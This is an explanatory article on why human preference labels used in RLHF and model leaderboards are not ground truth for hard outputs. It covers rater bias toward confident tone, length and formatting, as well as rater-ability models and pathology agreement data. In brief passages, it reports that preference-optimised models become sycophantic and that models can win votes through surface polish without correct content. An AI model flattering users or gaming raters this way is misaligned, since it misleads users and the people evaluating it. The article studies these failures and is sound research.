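# When human preference labels are not ground truth for hard model outputs

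## What a preference label records

A preference label records which of two answers to the same question a person, called the rater, picked as better. Developers use these labels in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method of training large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. RLHF follows a first stage in which the language model learns to predict text. Developers collect many thousands of labels, train a second model to predict them, and adjust the language model until its answers score well with the second model. Companies and researchers also use preference labels to rank finished models.

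A preference label is meant to be evidence that the chosen answer is better, for example more correct or clinically sounder. A rater can see most of what matters in a short, simple answer, but may lack the knowledge, time or tools to settle which of two long proofs or treatment plans is better. When that happens, the answers are hard outputs for that rater. The rater usually picks one anyway, and the resulting label looks like any other. In machine learning, "ground truth" means the correct answers used to train or test a model. Whether a preference label on a hard output counts as ground truth depends on how the label was produced and on what kind of truth the question has.

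### From a choice to a training signal

In reinforcement learning, a system tries things out and receives a number, the reward, that measures how well it did. Often nobody can write a rule for computing the reward. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues asked people instead. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game. They spent three to five seconds on each pair and marked one clip as better, both as equal, or the pair as impossible to compare. The researchers dropped the incomparable pairs and fitted a neural network to the rest, and that network supplied the reward. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. The method relies on people being able to recognise a good backflip even if they can't program one. It also helped that viewers could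 see almost everything about the backflip in the clip.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the same idea to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of the time, and called the result InstructGPT. The work went in three steps:

1. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. Contractors ranked between four and nine model outputs for each prompt, across some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine outputs yields 36 pairs. On these pairs the researchers trained a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score.
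3. The language model answered fresh prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a learning algorithm shifted the language model toward whatever scored higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model of step 1. No rater labelled anything in this step.

Raters preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

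To save money, the researchers had only one contractor label most comparisons, so a typical label recorded one person's judgment. The contractors had not written the prompts, so they had to guess what the user wanted. The researchers wrote the instructions on what counts as a good answer, and generally told them to skip items that needed expertise they lacked.

### The Bradley–Terry formula

Training a reward model requires a rule that connects scores to choices. The standard one comes from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

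P(A preferred) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A lead of 1 gives 0.73, a lead of 2 gives 0.88, and a lead of 4 gives 0.98. Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings giving an estimate of how likely one is to beat the other.

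During training, each labelled pair adds a penalty of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). If the chosen answer scores 2 higher than the rejected one, the penalty is 0.13; if it scores 2 lower, the penalty is 2.13. The training algorithm adjusts the scores to make the total penalty as small as possible. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) points out that only the differences between scores matter. Adding 100 to every score would change no prediction, so a score on its own doesn't show how good an answer is.

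If 80 percent of raters choose B over A, the formula gives a fitted gap of r(B) − r(A) = ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, whatever reasons those raters had. The quality of A and B affects this gap only through the raters' choices.

The formula also assumes idealised raters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists its assumptions: preferences never form cycles, a single number determines them, only the difference between two numbers counts, and no rater has habits that affect a whole batch of labels. Real choices do form cycles. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) traces this to different attributes dominating different comparisons, as when someone prefers A to B for its precision, B to C for its clarity, and C to A for its brevity.

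To allow for differences between raters, researchers have added a reliability parameter β, so that the probability of a rater preferring A to B becomes σ(β(r(A) − r(B))). A rater with a large β follows the reward order closely, and a rater with β = 0 chooses at random. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) uses a similar parameter for a rater's commitment, which runs from 0 for random labelling to 1 for the ideal case. That scale can represent a careless rater but has no value for one who is consistently wrong. One number per rater is also crude because, as Liu and colleagues note, the same person may be reliable on some kinds of prompt and much less reliable on others.

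For hard outputs, the most important assumption in the Bradley–Terry model is that raters make mistakes mainly on pairs with a small reward gap. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) gives this as part of the rationale for the model. When the gap is large, the rater is almost certain to choose correctly under the model. Christiano and colleagues did not believe this even for robot clips. They added a 10 percent chance that the rater answers at random, reasoning that human error does not fall to zero as the gap becomes extreme. Since a random answer is right half the time, this correction allows for 5 percent wrong choices even on pairs with the largest gaps. That is reasonable for lapses of attention, but it does not cover a rater who cannot see a certain kind of flaw, because that rater will miss it every time.

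### Quality, judgment and imitation

RLHF involves three quantities that are easy to confuse. True quality is how good the answer is by the standard the developers care about. The rater's judgment is an estimate of that quality, based on what the rater could see and knew. The reward model's score predicts the rater's judgment.

In InstructGPT, reward models predicted raters' choices about as well as other raters did. Raters who supplied the training data agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time. Reward models predicted the choices of the raters they had learned from 72.4 percent of the time, and those of raters held out from training 69.6 percent of the time. These figures measure agreement about labels, not whether the labels picked the better output. Lambert, in *Lecture 8* of an online RLHF course, calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy", where "accuracy" means only success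 at predicting labels.

More labels should help if the reward model mispredicts raters, but if the raters misjudge quality, more labels of the same kind make the reward model better at reproducing the misjudgment. Ouyang and colleagues suspected a mild case of this in their own model, InstructGPT. Asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that the result couldn't be predicted accurately. The researchers had instructed raters to reward humility about what one knows, and they thought the reward model had learned to favor hedging.

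### What "ground truth" can mean

Some questions have a checkable answer. Liu and colleagues reproduce a pair from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on chatbots, in which a user asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that it is good to check current sources. The rater chose the second answer. Ramaphosa had held the office since 2018, so anyone with a search engine can confirm the label. But nobody can tell from the label why the rater chose that answer. The rater may have known the fact, or may have liked the longer and more careful-sounding reply. For questions like this, saying that labels are not ground truth means only that a label can be wrong and that someone can show it is.

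For other questions, evidence about which answer was better arrives after the rating. Suppose two models advise on whether a patient with chest pain can safely go home. The rater's label is a forecast, because the rater doesn't know what will happen to the patient over the next month. Even then, one outcome is weak evidence, since reckless advice can turn out well by luck and nobody observes what would have happened to the same patient under the other advice. It takes many cases to learn whether a rater tends to choose good advice.

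When there is no better way to decide the answer, pooled expert opinion can serve as the reference standard. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) describes a set of mental healthcare tasks, many of them ambiguous, that clinicians annotated. It combines their annotations into a reference standard using a version of Bradley–Terry with a separate term for each annotator, in order to smooth the labels without erasing real differences between clinicians. The panel can still be wrong, so a single rater's label that departs from the consensus isn't necessarily mistaken.

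Some labels record a rater's taste or values. Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, by two different chatbots, and asks which is better. A rater who prefers the first is not mistaken in the way that someone who picks "Jacob Zuma" is. The label may still not be ground truth, because few people may share the rater's taste, or the rater may have had no settled preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions on which they held no stable opinion. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters from their own data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts.

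A single output can raise all of these questions. A reply to a patient may give a dose and a prognosis, choose between therapies, and show a particular bedside manner, but the rater gives the whole reply one label.

### Accuracy, agreement, reliability and validity

A patient asks how to use methotrexate for rheumatoid arthritis. The normal schedule is one dose a week, and taking that dose every day can be fatal. Answer A gives 15 mg once a week. Answer B gives 15 mg once a day, but is just as fluent and rather warmer. A rater with no training in pharmacology sees two competent replies. This pair has a hidden difference, meaning a large gap in quality that the rater cannot detect, so a wrong choice matters a lot. If B instead gave the right schedule and only listed the side effects in another order, the two answers would be a close pair, meaning two outputs so similar in quality that a wrong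 choice matters little.

Suppose ten raters split five to five on two pairs of responses. In the first pair, the responses are close in quality. In the second, one response gives a correct instruction and the other a potentially lethal one. The labels are identical for both pairs, so a Bradley–Terry model fits a reward gap of zero to each. That is about right for the first pair, but for the second it means the reward model has learned to score the potentially lethal instruction the same as the correct one.

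Suppose instead that eight of the ten raters vote for the daily-dose answer because of its warmer tone. Four terms that people often use loosely now refer to different things.

- **Accuracy** is how often labels match the truth, where someone can establish it. Here it is 20 percent.
- **Agreement** is how often raters give the same label, right or wrong. Ten raters form 45 pairs of people, of which 29 gave matching labels, so agreement is 64 percent.
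- **Reliability** is how far repeated or independent measurements give the same result. If the same raters vote eight to two again next month, reliability is high.
- **Validity** is how far a measurement captures what its users want it to measure. The developers wanted clinical soundness and got something closer to warmth, so validity is poor.

Adding more raters would not make this label more accurate. Averaging reduces random error, the mistakes that differ from one rater to the next, but not systematic error, the mistakes that raters share. A thousand raters of the same kind would vote about 800 to 200 for the daily dose, and using the majority vote as the label would lower accuracy from 20 percent to zero.

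Preference labels can be invalid even when no one makes a factual mistake. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater takes to mean informative and another takes to mean emotionally supportive. A rater who always uses the first meaning will look perfectly consistent on a retest. But if the developers meant the second, the labels reliably measure the wrong thing, and no check on that rater's consistency will reveal the problem.

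### Where human preferences still enter

Developers still train on human preferences, but they now also use rubrics (written lists of criteria), language models that act as graders, and automatic checks such as running a program's tests. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists human-preference data among the material for the later training of the Gemini 3 Pro family. In its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that crowd workers help improve its models through "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. OpenAI is less specific about GPT-5.6, mentioning only data that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate. None of the three companies says how much of its training relies on preferences.

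Companies now pay for model evaluations based on human preferences. Arena runs a public leaderboard built on users' choices between model answers, and it also sells comparison tests to companies. According to Lambert, it reached annualised revenue of about $100 million in 2026, within roughly eight months of starting to sell these tests.

Newer training methods use human judgment at a different point in the process. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) uses people's choices between long research reports to train a model that writes rubrics, which then supply the reward. Human preferences remain the primary signal, supplemented by format checks and a model's quality scores. Rubric writers trained on the preference signal alone matched about 65 percent of human choices on a held-out test set. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for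 Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes a reward that combines rubric scores, an overall score and code-based checks. It uses human preferences only to evaluate the result, in a small blinded comparison with three non-expert raters alongside several model judges. The code-based checks could verify length, keywords, formatting and simple structure, but they could not have caught the difference between a daily and a weekly dose unless someone had already known to write that check.

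## How raters judge answers from visible features

A rater can see an answer's length but has to infer its correctness from what is on the page, such as a calculation that works out, a confident tone or tidy headings. Psychologists have studied this kind of inference since the 1950s, using a framework called the lens model.

### The lens model

Egon Brunswik, a psychologist of perception, built the lens model on an analogy from his colleague Fritz Heider. A person must judge something they can't observe directly, such as tomorrow's weather, from cues that indicate it imperfectly, such as today's temperature. The cues are the lens through which the person views the object. *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) describes two links for each cue. A cue's ecological validity is how strongly it relates to the truth, and its utilization is how strongly it relates to the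 person's judgments. The correlation between the judgments and the truth is the person's achievement.

Kenneth Hammond applied the model to clinicians in 1955. Ten clinical psychologists estimated the IQ of 78 patients from four features of their responses to the Rorschach inkblot test. The median correlation between a psychologist's estimates and the patients' scores on a standard IQ test was 0.47. Hammond also measured how each feature related to the estimates and to the scores, so he could check whether a clinician gave a feature too much weight.

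The same check makes sense for preference labels. On a set of medical questions, length might correlate weakly with correctness but strongly with which answer raters choose. An error that a rater finds by recalculating a dose is also a cue, and a far more valid one, but finding it takes time and knowledge, while a rater can notice surface features without either.

*Brunswik's fundamental principle explained* (Scholten, Schumacher and Kelber, 2026) reviews experiments in which participants predict an outcome from several cues and learn after each attempt whether they were right. Participants first follow the most salient cues, then shift toward the valid ones with experience. Raters who label hard outputs seldom get such feedback, because usually nobody available knows the right answer.

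### The lens model equation

To work out why a judge does well or badly, researchers fit two linear models to the same cues. One predicts the truth and the other predicts the judge's own judgments. Achievement then splits into parts:

r_a = G · R_e · R_s + C · √((1 − R_e²)(1 − R_s²))

- **r_a** is achievement.
- **R_e** is predictability, or how well the cues predict the truth when someone weights them as well as possible.
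- **R_s** is consistency, or how well a fixed weighting of the cues predicts what the judge will say.
- **G** is matching, the correlation between the two models' predictions. It is 1 when the judge weights the cues in the proportions they deserve.
- **C** is the correlation between what the two models leave unexplained. It is above zero if, for example, the judge picks up on a telling combination of cues that a simple weighted sum misses.

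Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, cite an average of only 0.08 for C and leave it out of their analysis. Achievement is then roughly the product of R_e, R_s and G. If R_e is 0.8, R_s is 0.9 and G is 0.6, achievement is 0.43. Making the judge perfectly consistent (R_s = 1) raises it only to 0.48, while correcting the judge's weights (G = 1) raises it to 0.72. An achievement of 0.43 is close to average. *A Meta-Analysis of Judgment Achievement as Defined by the Lens Model Equation* pooled 29 studies with 1,032 people and found an average of 0.42, with 0.22 for studies in psychology.

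Researchers have also tried replacing judges with linear models of their judgments, which is known in this field as bootstrapping. The model is perfectly consistent, but it keeps the weight the judge gave each feature. According to Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, earlier meta-analyses generally found only a slight gain from bootstrapping. A reward model replaces its raters in a similar way. It is consistent but likely to keep their weights.

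### A two-term model for pairs

The lens model equation deals with judgments of single items, while most preference labels compare two. For pairs, it helps to add a surface term to the Bradley–Terry formula. The result is an illustration, and nobody has fitted its numbers to data:

P(A preferred) = σ(a·Δq + g·Δs)

Here Δq is the quality gap between A and B, and Δs is the gap in surface appeal. The rater's ability to detect quality is a, and the pull of surface features is g. Let A be the better answer (Δq = 1) and B the more polished one (Δs = −1). With a = 2 and g = 0.5, the sum is 1.5 and the better answer wins 82 percent of the time. With a = 0.2 and the same g, the sum is −0.3 and the better answer wins 43 percent of the time. If the better answer is also the more polished one, both raters do well enough:

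| Rater | Better answer is less polished | Better answer is more polished |
|---|---|---|
| a = 2, g = 0.5 | 82% | 92% |
| a = 0.2, g = 0.5 | 43% | 67% |

The two raters are equally susceptible to polish but differ in *a*, how much they can see of anything else, which falls as questions get harder for the rater. As *a* falls to zero, choices depend on surface features rather than becoming random, as they would with a low reliability parameter β. In this example, the better answer wins only 38 percent of the time.

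*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a 2024 workshop paper, proposes a related change to Bradley–Terry that accounts for how closely a rater's feedback is expected to match their true preferences. In a setting where raters were likely to be unreliable, the adjusted models gave more weight to factuality than existing methods did.

The choices alone don't reveal a and g. Under the formula, the better answer wins 43 percent of the time when a = 0.2 and g = 0.5, but also when the rater is perceptive and very fond of polish, with a = 2 and g = 2.3. To tell these raters apart, a researcher has to vary the surface gap while holding the quality gap fixed, or at least tracking how it changes.

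### Confident wording and flattery

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tried this with tone. They asked five language models for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and added a hidden instruction to some of the requests. One version told the model to answer in a cautious and uncertain way, as if it did not know the topic. Another told it to be authoritative and persuasive. Crowdworkers then marked the errors they found, with instructions to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. Since a change of tone could also change how many errors an answer really contained, the three researchers carefully checked a subset themselves. These are the shares of answers marked as containing a factual error, leaving out refusals:

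| Tone requested | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the group where the researchers found the most. By these rates, the crowdworkers caught at best about one in eleven flawed answers in the authoritative group and a little over half in the cautious group. The researchers had designed the experiment and expected assertiveness to matter, so they were not neutral judges, but their bias would have to be very large to produce a gap this large. They also varied the complexity of the language, which made little difference to how many factual errors the crowdworkers reported.

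In another part of the study, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters an answer that belonged to a different question. The swap makes the answer irrelevant but no less factual. Raters correctly marked it down for relevance, but they also marked it down for factual errors. Their overall impression of the answer seems to have influenced their ratings of specific qualities.

Overall quality scores from separate raters correlated at 0.68 with ratings of assertiveness. That correlation is weaker evidence, because good answers may sound more assured. How much a cue influences raters also depends on their instructions, which for InstructGPT favored humility.

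Flattery is harder to isolate because, although a compliment can be added to any answer without changing its substance, agreeing with a user's mistaken belief changes the content. The effect of flattery also depends on the reader. A reply agreeing that a diet cures arthritis will please someone who believes it and annoy someone who doesn't, so the effect may cancel out across users with different beliefs. It may not appear at all when a crowdworker rates answers to somebody else's question. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* lists agreement with the user among the features that reward models often favor too heavily over factual correctness. Hosking and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Sharma and others, which found that optimizing models for preferences can make them more sycophantic and less truthful. Both findings concern trained models, so they are only indirect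 evidence of how strongly flattery sways raters.

### Length

Thorough legal memos are usually long, which makes it hard to separate a rater's response to quality from a response to length. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 carry out 30 legal tasks under prompts that asked for excellent, good or intermediate work. Practising lawyers compared the results in pairs, taking a median of just under two minutes, and chose the output whose prompt had asked for better work 66.9 percent of the time. That output was also the longer one in 99.3 percent of pairs, so we can't tell from these choices whether the lawyers were responding to its length or to the quality the prompt asked for.

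The researchers therefore brought back 12 of the lawyers and reversed the length difference. They kept each excellent output and generated a new version of the weaker one, longer than the excellent output by about as much as the old version had been shorter. For example, if the excellent memo had 1,500 words and the weaker one had 1,000, the new version had about 2,000. Over 300 matched comparisons, the excellent output's win rate fell from 70.3 to 43.7 percent.

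Only the sign of Δs was supposed to change, so the two percentages give a rough estimate of both terms in the formula, about 0.30 for quality and 0.56 for length. Yang and colleagues make a similar calculation directly on the percentages and associate about 66 percent of the excellent outputs' original advantage with length. The 95 percent interval is wide, from roughly 44 to 94 percent.

The estimate also assumes that the rewritten rivals were no better than the originals, which may be false. A model given twice as many words may add useful analysis, and Yang and colleagues say they can't separate length bias from real improvement. There is also some evidence that the lawyers did not simply prefer longer outputs. In the original comparisons, they did not favor the longer output more strongly when the difference in length was greater. If they had gone by length alone, they would have picked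 the higher level almost every time instead of two times in three.

Length affects raters' judgments more in some settings than in others. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, found that people preferred longer responses most strongly in Hindi, where they chose the longer one 85.6 percent of the time when judging relevance. Hosking and colleagues found that quality scores rose with length until answers became repetitive, which is consistent with raters wanting completeness and not just more words.

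### Formatting and style-adjusted rankings

Public leaderboards, or arenas, offer far more data than any experiment, but nobody controls what the answers look like. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. Users there type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and pick a winner. The researchers used a formula much like the two-term model:

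P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + Σ γ_f·Δf)

Each β is a model's overall strength, each Δf is the difference between the two answers in one feature, such as the amount of bold text, and each γ_f is that feature's association with winning. Ranking models by β gives a style-adjusted leaderboard. The established platform, Arena, has used this kind of adjustment by default since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026). Its adjustment covers answer length and the numbers of headers, list items and bold passages.

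When the formula included all measured features, one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 11 percent higher odds of winning, and one standard deviation more length with 8 percent higher odds. These effects are small, since an 11 percent rise in the odds turns an even contest into a 52.6 percent chance of winning. But they add up because some models format heavily in every answer. The full adjustment moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. On the live Compar:IA leaderboard in July 2026, turning on the site's own style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th.

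Zilinskas and colleagues tested whether adjusting the ranking made it more accurate by comparing the raw and adjusted versions with measures of capability that don't depend on votes. Across 38 models, the raw ranking had a correlation of 0.717 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, their main broad measure. Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation to 0.703, and adjusting for everything lowered it to 0.635. The formatting adjustment lowered the correlation on all seven capability measures, although each difference was small enough to be chance. The main comparison didn't include GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium, so it doesn't show whether their changes in rank were justified.

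One likely reason is that β measures a model's average strength, not the quality of a particular answer. When an answer is both better than the model's average and better laid out, the formula attributes the extra quality to the layout. γ_f is therefore an imperfect estimate of g, and subtracting it can remove some real quality along with the bias.

The association between bold text and winning votes was also much weaker in longer conversations. When users voted after a single exchange, a one-standard-deviation increase in bold text was associated with 15.8 percent higher odds of winning, compared with 3.1 percent after several exchanges. Users who have watched a model follow instructions and respond to corrections may need visual cues less. But users choose whether to continue a conversation, so the two groups may differ in other ways.

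### Whether presentation is part of quality

Many people would not call this a mistake. A clear answer is better than a muddled one, and a patient may miss a dosing schedule buried in long, unbroken text. There is good evidence for this view. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 103 studies with 12,201 participants, in which headings, emphasis and similar signals helped people retain and apply what they learned. On this view, g should not be zero, and a rater who ignored layout would be judging badly.

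Experiments that hold content fixed can help distinguish raters' mistakes from reasonable preferences for formatting. A researcher shows different raters plain and formatted versions of the same answer, with identical wording. If raters report fewer factual errors in the formatted version, they are wrong, because formatting doesn't change whether a statement is true. If they only say that the formatted version is better overall, they may be right. The researcher can then format the worse of two answers and see how much quality raters will give up for formatting. In the methotrexate example, good headings improve the answer that correctly gives a weekly dose, but they make the answer that wrongly gives a daily dose more dangerous because the patient will find the wrong dose faster.

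The studies of tone and length only approximate this design. Hosking and colleagues asked raters about factual errors, which don't depend on tone, but their instructions changed the answers' content as well as their tone, and they had to correct for this by checking answers themselves. Yang and colleagues held one answer in each pair fixed and rewrote the other. Arenas hold nothing fixed, and Zilinskas and colleagues recommend that they randomly vary the formatting of otherwise identical answers. The current evidence that raters mistake style for substance is strongest for confident wording. Raters plausibly make the same mistake with length and formatting, but its size is uncertain.

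### When a surface feature is a fair guide

A surface feature helps raters judge quality when whatever produces it also makes the answer better. Someone who understands a topic can usually organise it well, and a careless writer tends to be careless about both facts and headings. If the more polished answer is better in 80 percent of pairs, a rater who can't judge the substance at all will be right 80 percent of the time by always choosing the more polished answer, and that may be the best that rater can do.

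How well this works depends on the set of answers, and the rater may not notice when the set changes. When polish accompanies the better answer in 80 percent of pairs, the perceptive rater in the table (a = 2) is right 90 percent of the time and the other rater (a = 0.2) is right 62 percent of the time. If polish accompanies the better answer in only 30 percent of pairs, the perceptive rater is still right 85 percent of the time, but the other's accuracy falls to 50 percent, no better than chance.

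Such a drop can happen once writers learn what raters like. A language model can easily produce headings and a confident tone, whether or not the content is right. Developers who train a model on preference labels, or tune it to climb a leaderboard, push it toward whatever wins votes, and the easiest way to win votes may be to improve only these surface features. Raters can keep weighting the cues exactly as before, so their consistency, R_s, stays the same while their accuracy falls. Yang and colleagues produced a small version of this change by reversing the lengths. Length first pointed to the intended better output in nearly every pair, then to the worse one in every pair, and the lawyers' choices shifted with it.

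## How accuracy changes with difficulty and expertise

In the two-term model, a rater's ability to detect quality, *a*, falls as questions get harder for that rater, so it depends on both the question and the rater. Decades ago, test designers learned to separate these two influences, and medical researchers have measured how doctors' judgments vary with both. Their results matter to developers, who can spend money on more raters, better-qualified raters or more time per label.

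### Difficulty and ability as numbers

Item response theory, the statistical theory behind many standardised tests, gives every test-taker an ability θ and every question a difficulty b. In the simplest version, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960,

P(correct answer) = σ(θ − b)

where σ is the same sigmoid function as in Bradley–Terry. A student whose ability equals a question's difficulty answers it correctly half the time. Examiners have an answer key, so they can estimate both numbers from the marks.

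Developers have no answer key for most preference labels. In 2009 Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, tackled the same problem for crowdworkers' labels on images. Their model, GLAD (short for Generative model of Labels, Abilities, and Difficulties), handles questions with two possible answers:

P(correct label) = σ(α · β)

Here α is the rater's ability and β is the item's easiness, which is always positive (its difficulty is 1/β). Any rater with a positive α is almost always right on a very easy item, but everyone's accuracy approaches 50 percent as items get very hard. A rater with α = 0 is guessing, and a rater with a negative α tends to pick the wrong answer, through malice or misunderstanding.

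Suppose a pharmacist with α = 3 and two lay raters with α = 0.5 compare answers A and B, one of which is correct. On a pair with β = 1, the pharmacist has a 95 percent chance of being right and each lay rater has a 62 percent chance. The pharmacist picks A and the lay raters pick B. If A and B were equally likely to be correct beforehand, each vote adds α · β to the log odds of the chosen answer. The log odds of A are 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2, so A is correct with probability 0.88, although a majority vote would choose B. Six lay raters choosing B would cancel out the pharmacist's vote. On a harder pair with β = 0.2, the same three votes make A correct with probability only 0.60, because the pharmacist is also much less reliable on that pair.

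GLAD also implies that expertise matters most at middling difficulty:

| Easiness β | Pharmacist (α = 3) | Lay rater (α = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | over 99% | 92% |
| 1 | 95% | 62% |
| 0.2 | 65% | 52% |
| 0.05 | 54% | 51% |

Nobody knows α or β in advance, so the fitting procedure starts from guesses. It uses them to estimate how likely each answer is to be correct, adjusts the abilities and difficulties to match, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilize. Raters who often agree with the answers it estimates are probably correct get high ability estimates.

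Whitehill and colleagues tested GLAD, which weights the votes, on 160 photographs of smiles that 20 crowdworkers sorted into smiles of enjoyment and social smiles. The difference lies in a muscle around the eyes and is hard even for experts to spot. Labeling every smile social would have matched the verdicts of two certified experts on 64 percent of the photographs. Majority votes matched them on 71.9 percent and GLAD on 78.1 percent, which still left 35 photographs where GLAD disagreed with the experts.

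A simulation suggests that weighting labelers helps most when few of them are reliable on hard items. Fifty artificial labelers sorted 1,000 images, half of them hard. On the hard images, good labelers were right 95 percent of the time and bad ones 54 percent. Majority voting got 11.2 percent of all images wrong, compared with 8.4 percent for a method that estimated labeler ability but not image difficulty, and 4.5 percent for GLAD. The paper gives the ratio of good to bad labelers as 25 to 1, but a majority vote with 48 good labelers would almost never fail, so the ratio was presumably reversed. If so, GLAD identified the two reliable labelers when the other 48 were close to guessing on hard images.

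Researchers still use the model. *CleanPatrick* (2025) applied it to dermatology images labelled by annotators who ranged from novices to experts. The researchers had little control over who took part, so they started by assuming that annotators' abilities centred on zero, the level of chance.

### When most raters make the same mistake

GLAD cannot determine from the labels alone whether most raters are right. If every inferred answer in a fitted model is reversed and the sign of every rater's ability is flipped, the model predicts the same labels as before. The data therefore fit equally well whether most raters are competent or most are mistaken. Whitehill and colleagues resolve this by assuming at the start that abilities centre on 1, which is reasonable for most tasks because people usually do better than chance.

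GLAD fails on the methotrexate pair, where eight of ten raters chose the answer with the potentially fatal daily dose. If all ten raters have ability α = 1 and the pair has β = 1, the log odds in favor of the daily dose are 8 − 2 = 6, and GLAD assigns a 99.8 percent probability that it is correct. If the two dissenters are pharmacists with α = 3, the log odds fall to 8 − 6 = 2 and the probability to 88 percent. The pharmacists would need abilities above 4 for GLAD to favor their answer.

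GLAD would also have to infer the pharmacists' expertise from their labels. If lay raters handle most questions in the dataset well, the pharmacists will usually agree with the consensus and receive high ability estimates. But if most questions resemble the methotrexate pair, the pharmacists will keep disagreeing with the consensus, and GLAD will rate the two people who know the answer as the least able in the group.

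The formula is also limited because difficulty can only pull a rater's accuracy toward 50 percent, so a rater with positive ability never does worse than chance on any item. GLAD has no counterpart to the surface term g, so it cannot represent lay raters who do well on most questions but are reliably wrong on pairs like the methotrexate one. Whitehill and colleagues tested GLAD on labelers who tended to give the opposite of the true answer, and it detected them and reversed their labels. But those labelers were easy to spot because they were a minority and went wrong on every kind of image.

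One remedy is to set the answers to some items to their known values, so that the ability estimates don't depend only on consensus. The known items have to resemble the hard ones. Lay raters who correctly identify the president of South Africa will get high ability estimates that don't measure their knowledge of pharmacology. Someone also has to establish the correct answers to the hard items, which in medicine often means asking a panel of experts.

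### Breast biopsies

Between 2011 and 2014, 115 practising pathologists in eight US states each diagnosed 60 breast biopsies from a set of 240, examining one slide per biopsy under a microscope with no time limit. The researchers grouped the diagnoses into four categories: benign, atypia (abnormal growth that raises the risk of later cancer), ductal carcinoma in situ or DCIS (abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts), and invasive cancer. Three internationally recognised specialists had already read all 240 slides separately and then met to settle their differences, and their consensus served as the reference standard.

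The pathologists matched the consensus in 75.3 percent of 6,900 readings. They matched it in 96 percent of readings of invasive cancer but only 48 percent of readings of atypia. For atypia, they gave a milder diagnosis than the consensus in 35 percent of readings and a more serious one in 17 percent. The overall figure understates agreement in ordinary practice, because atypia accounts for 4 to 10 percent of biopsies and the researchers deliberately made it 30 percent of the set.

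Brunyé, Eddy and colleagues (2016), in *Pupil diameter changes reflect difficulty and diagnostic accuracy during medical image interpretation*, took 24 slides from the same set and recorded the eye movements of doctors at two university medical centers as they read 12 slides each. They recruited six faculty members and 16 residents, who are doctors still in specialist training, and had usable data from 21 of the 22. These are the rates of agreement with the consensus in both studies:

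| Consensus diagnosis | Three specialists, before discussion | 115 practising pathologists | 21 faculty and residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invasive cancer | 97% | 96% | 91% |
| Benign | 91% | 87% | 71% |
| DCIS | 97% | 84% | 35% |
| Atypia | 80% | 48% | 39% |

The specialists' column overstates their accuracy, since their own opinions went into the consensus. They still disagreed with it far more often on atypia than on DCIS or invasive cancer. The practising pathologists did much better than the mostly junior group on DCIS, but only slightly better on atypia. That would make sense if experience helps doctors recognise DCIS more than it helps them decide where atypia begins. The comparison is rough because the groups read different selections of slides.

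In the eye-tracking study, faculty agreed with the consensus more often than residents (0.70 versus 0.55), with no sign that the gap differed between categories. GLAD would predict a narrower gap on the easiest slides, but the study could easily have missed this because it had so few faculty members and each read only two invasive cancers.

Among the 115 practising pathologists, agreement with the consensus varied less with expertise than it did from slide to slide. Those who had specialist breast training, or whose colleagues regarded them as experts, matched the consensus 79 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for the rest. The rate was 80 percent for pathologists who read at least 20 breast cases a week and 72 percent for those who read fewer than five.

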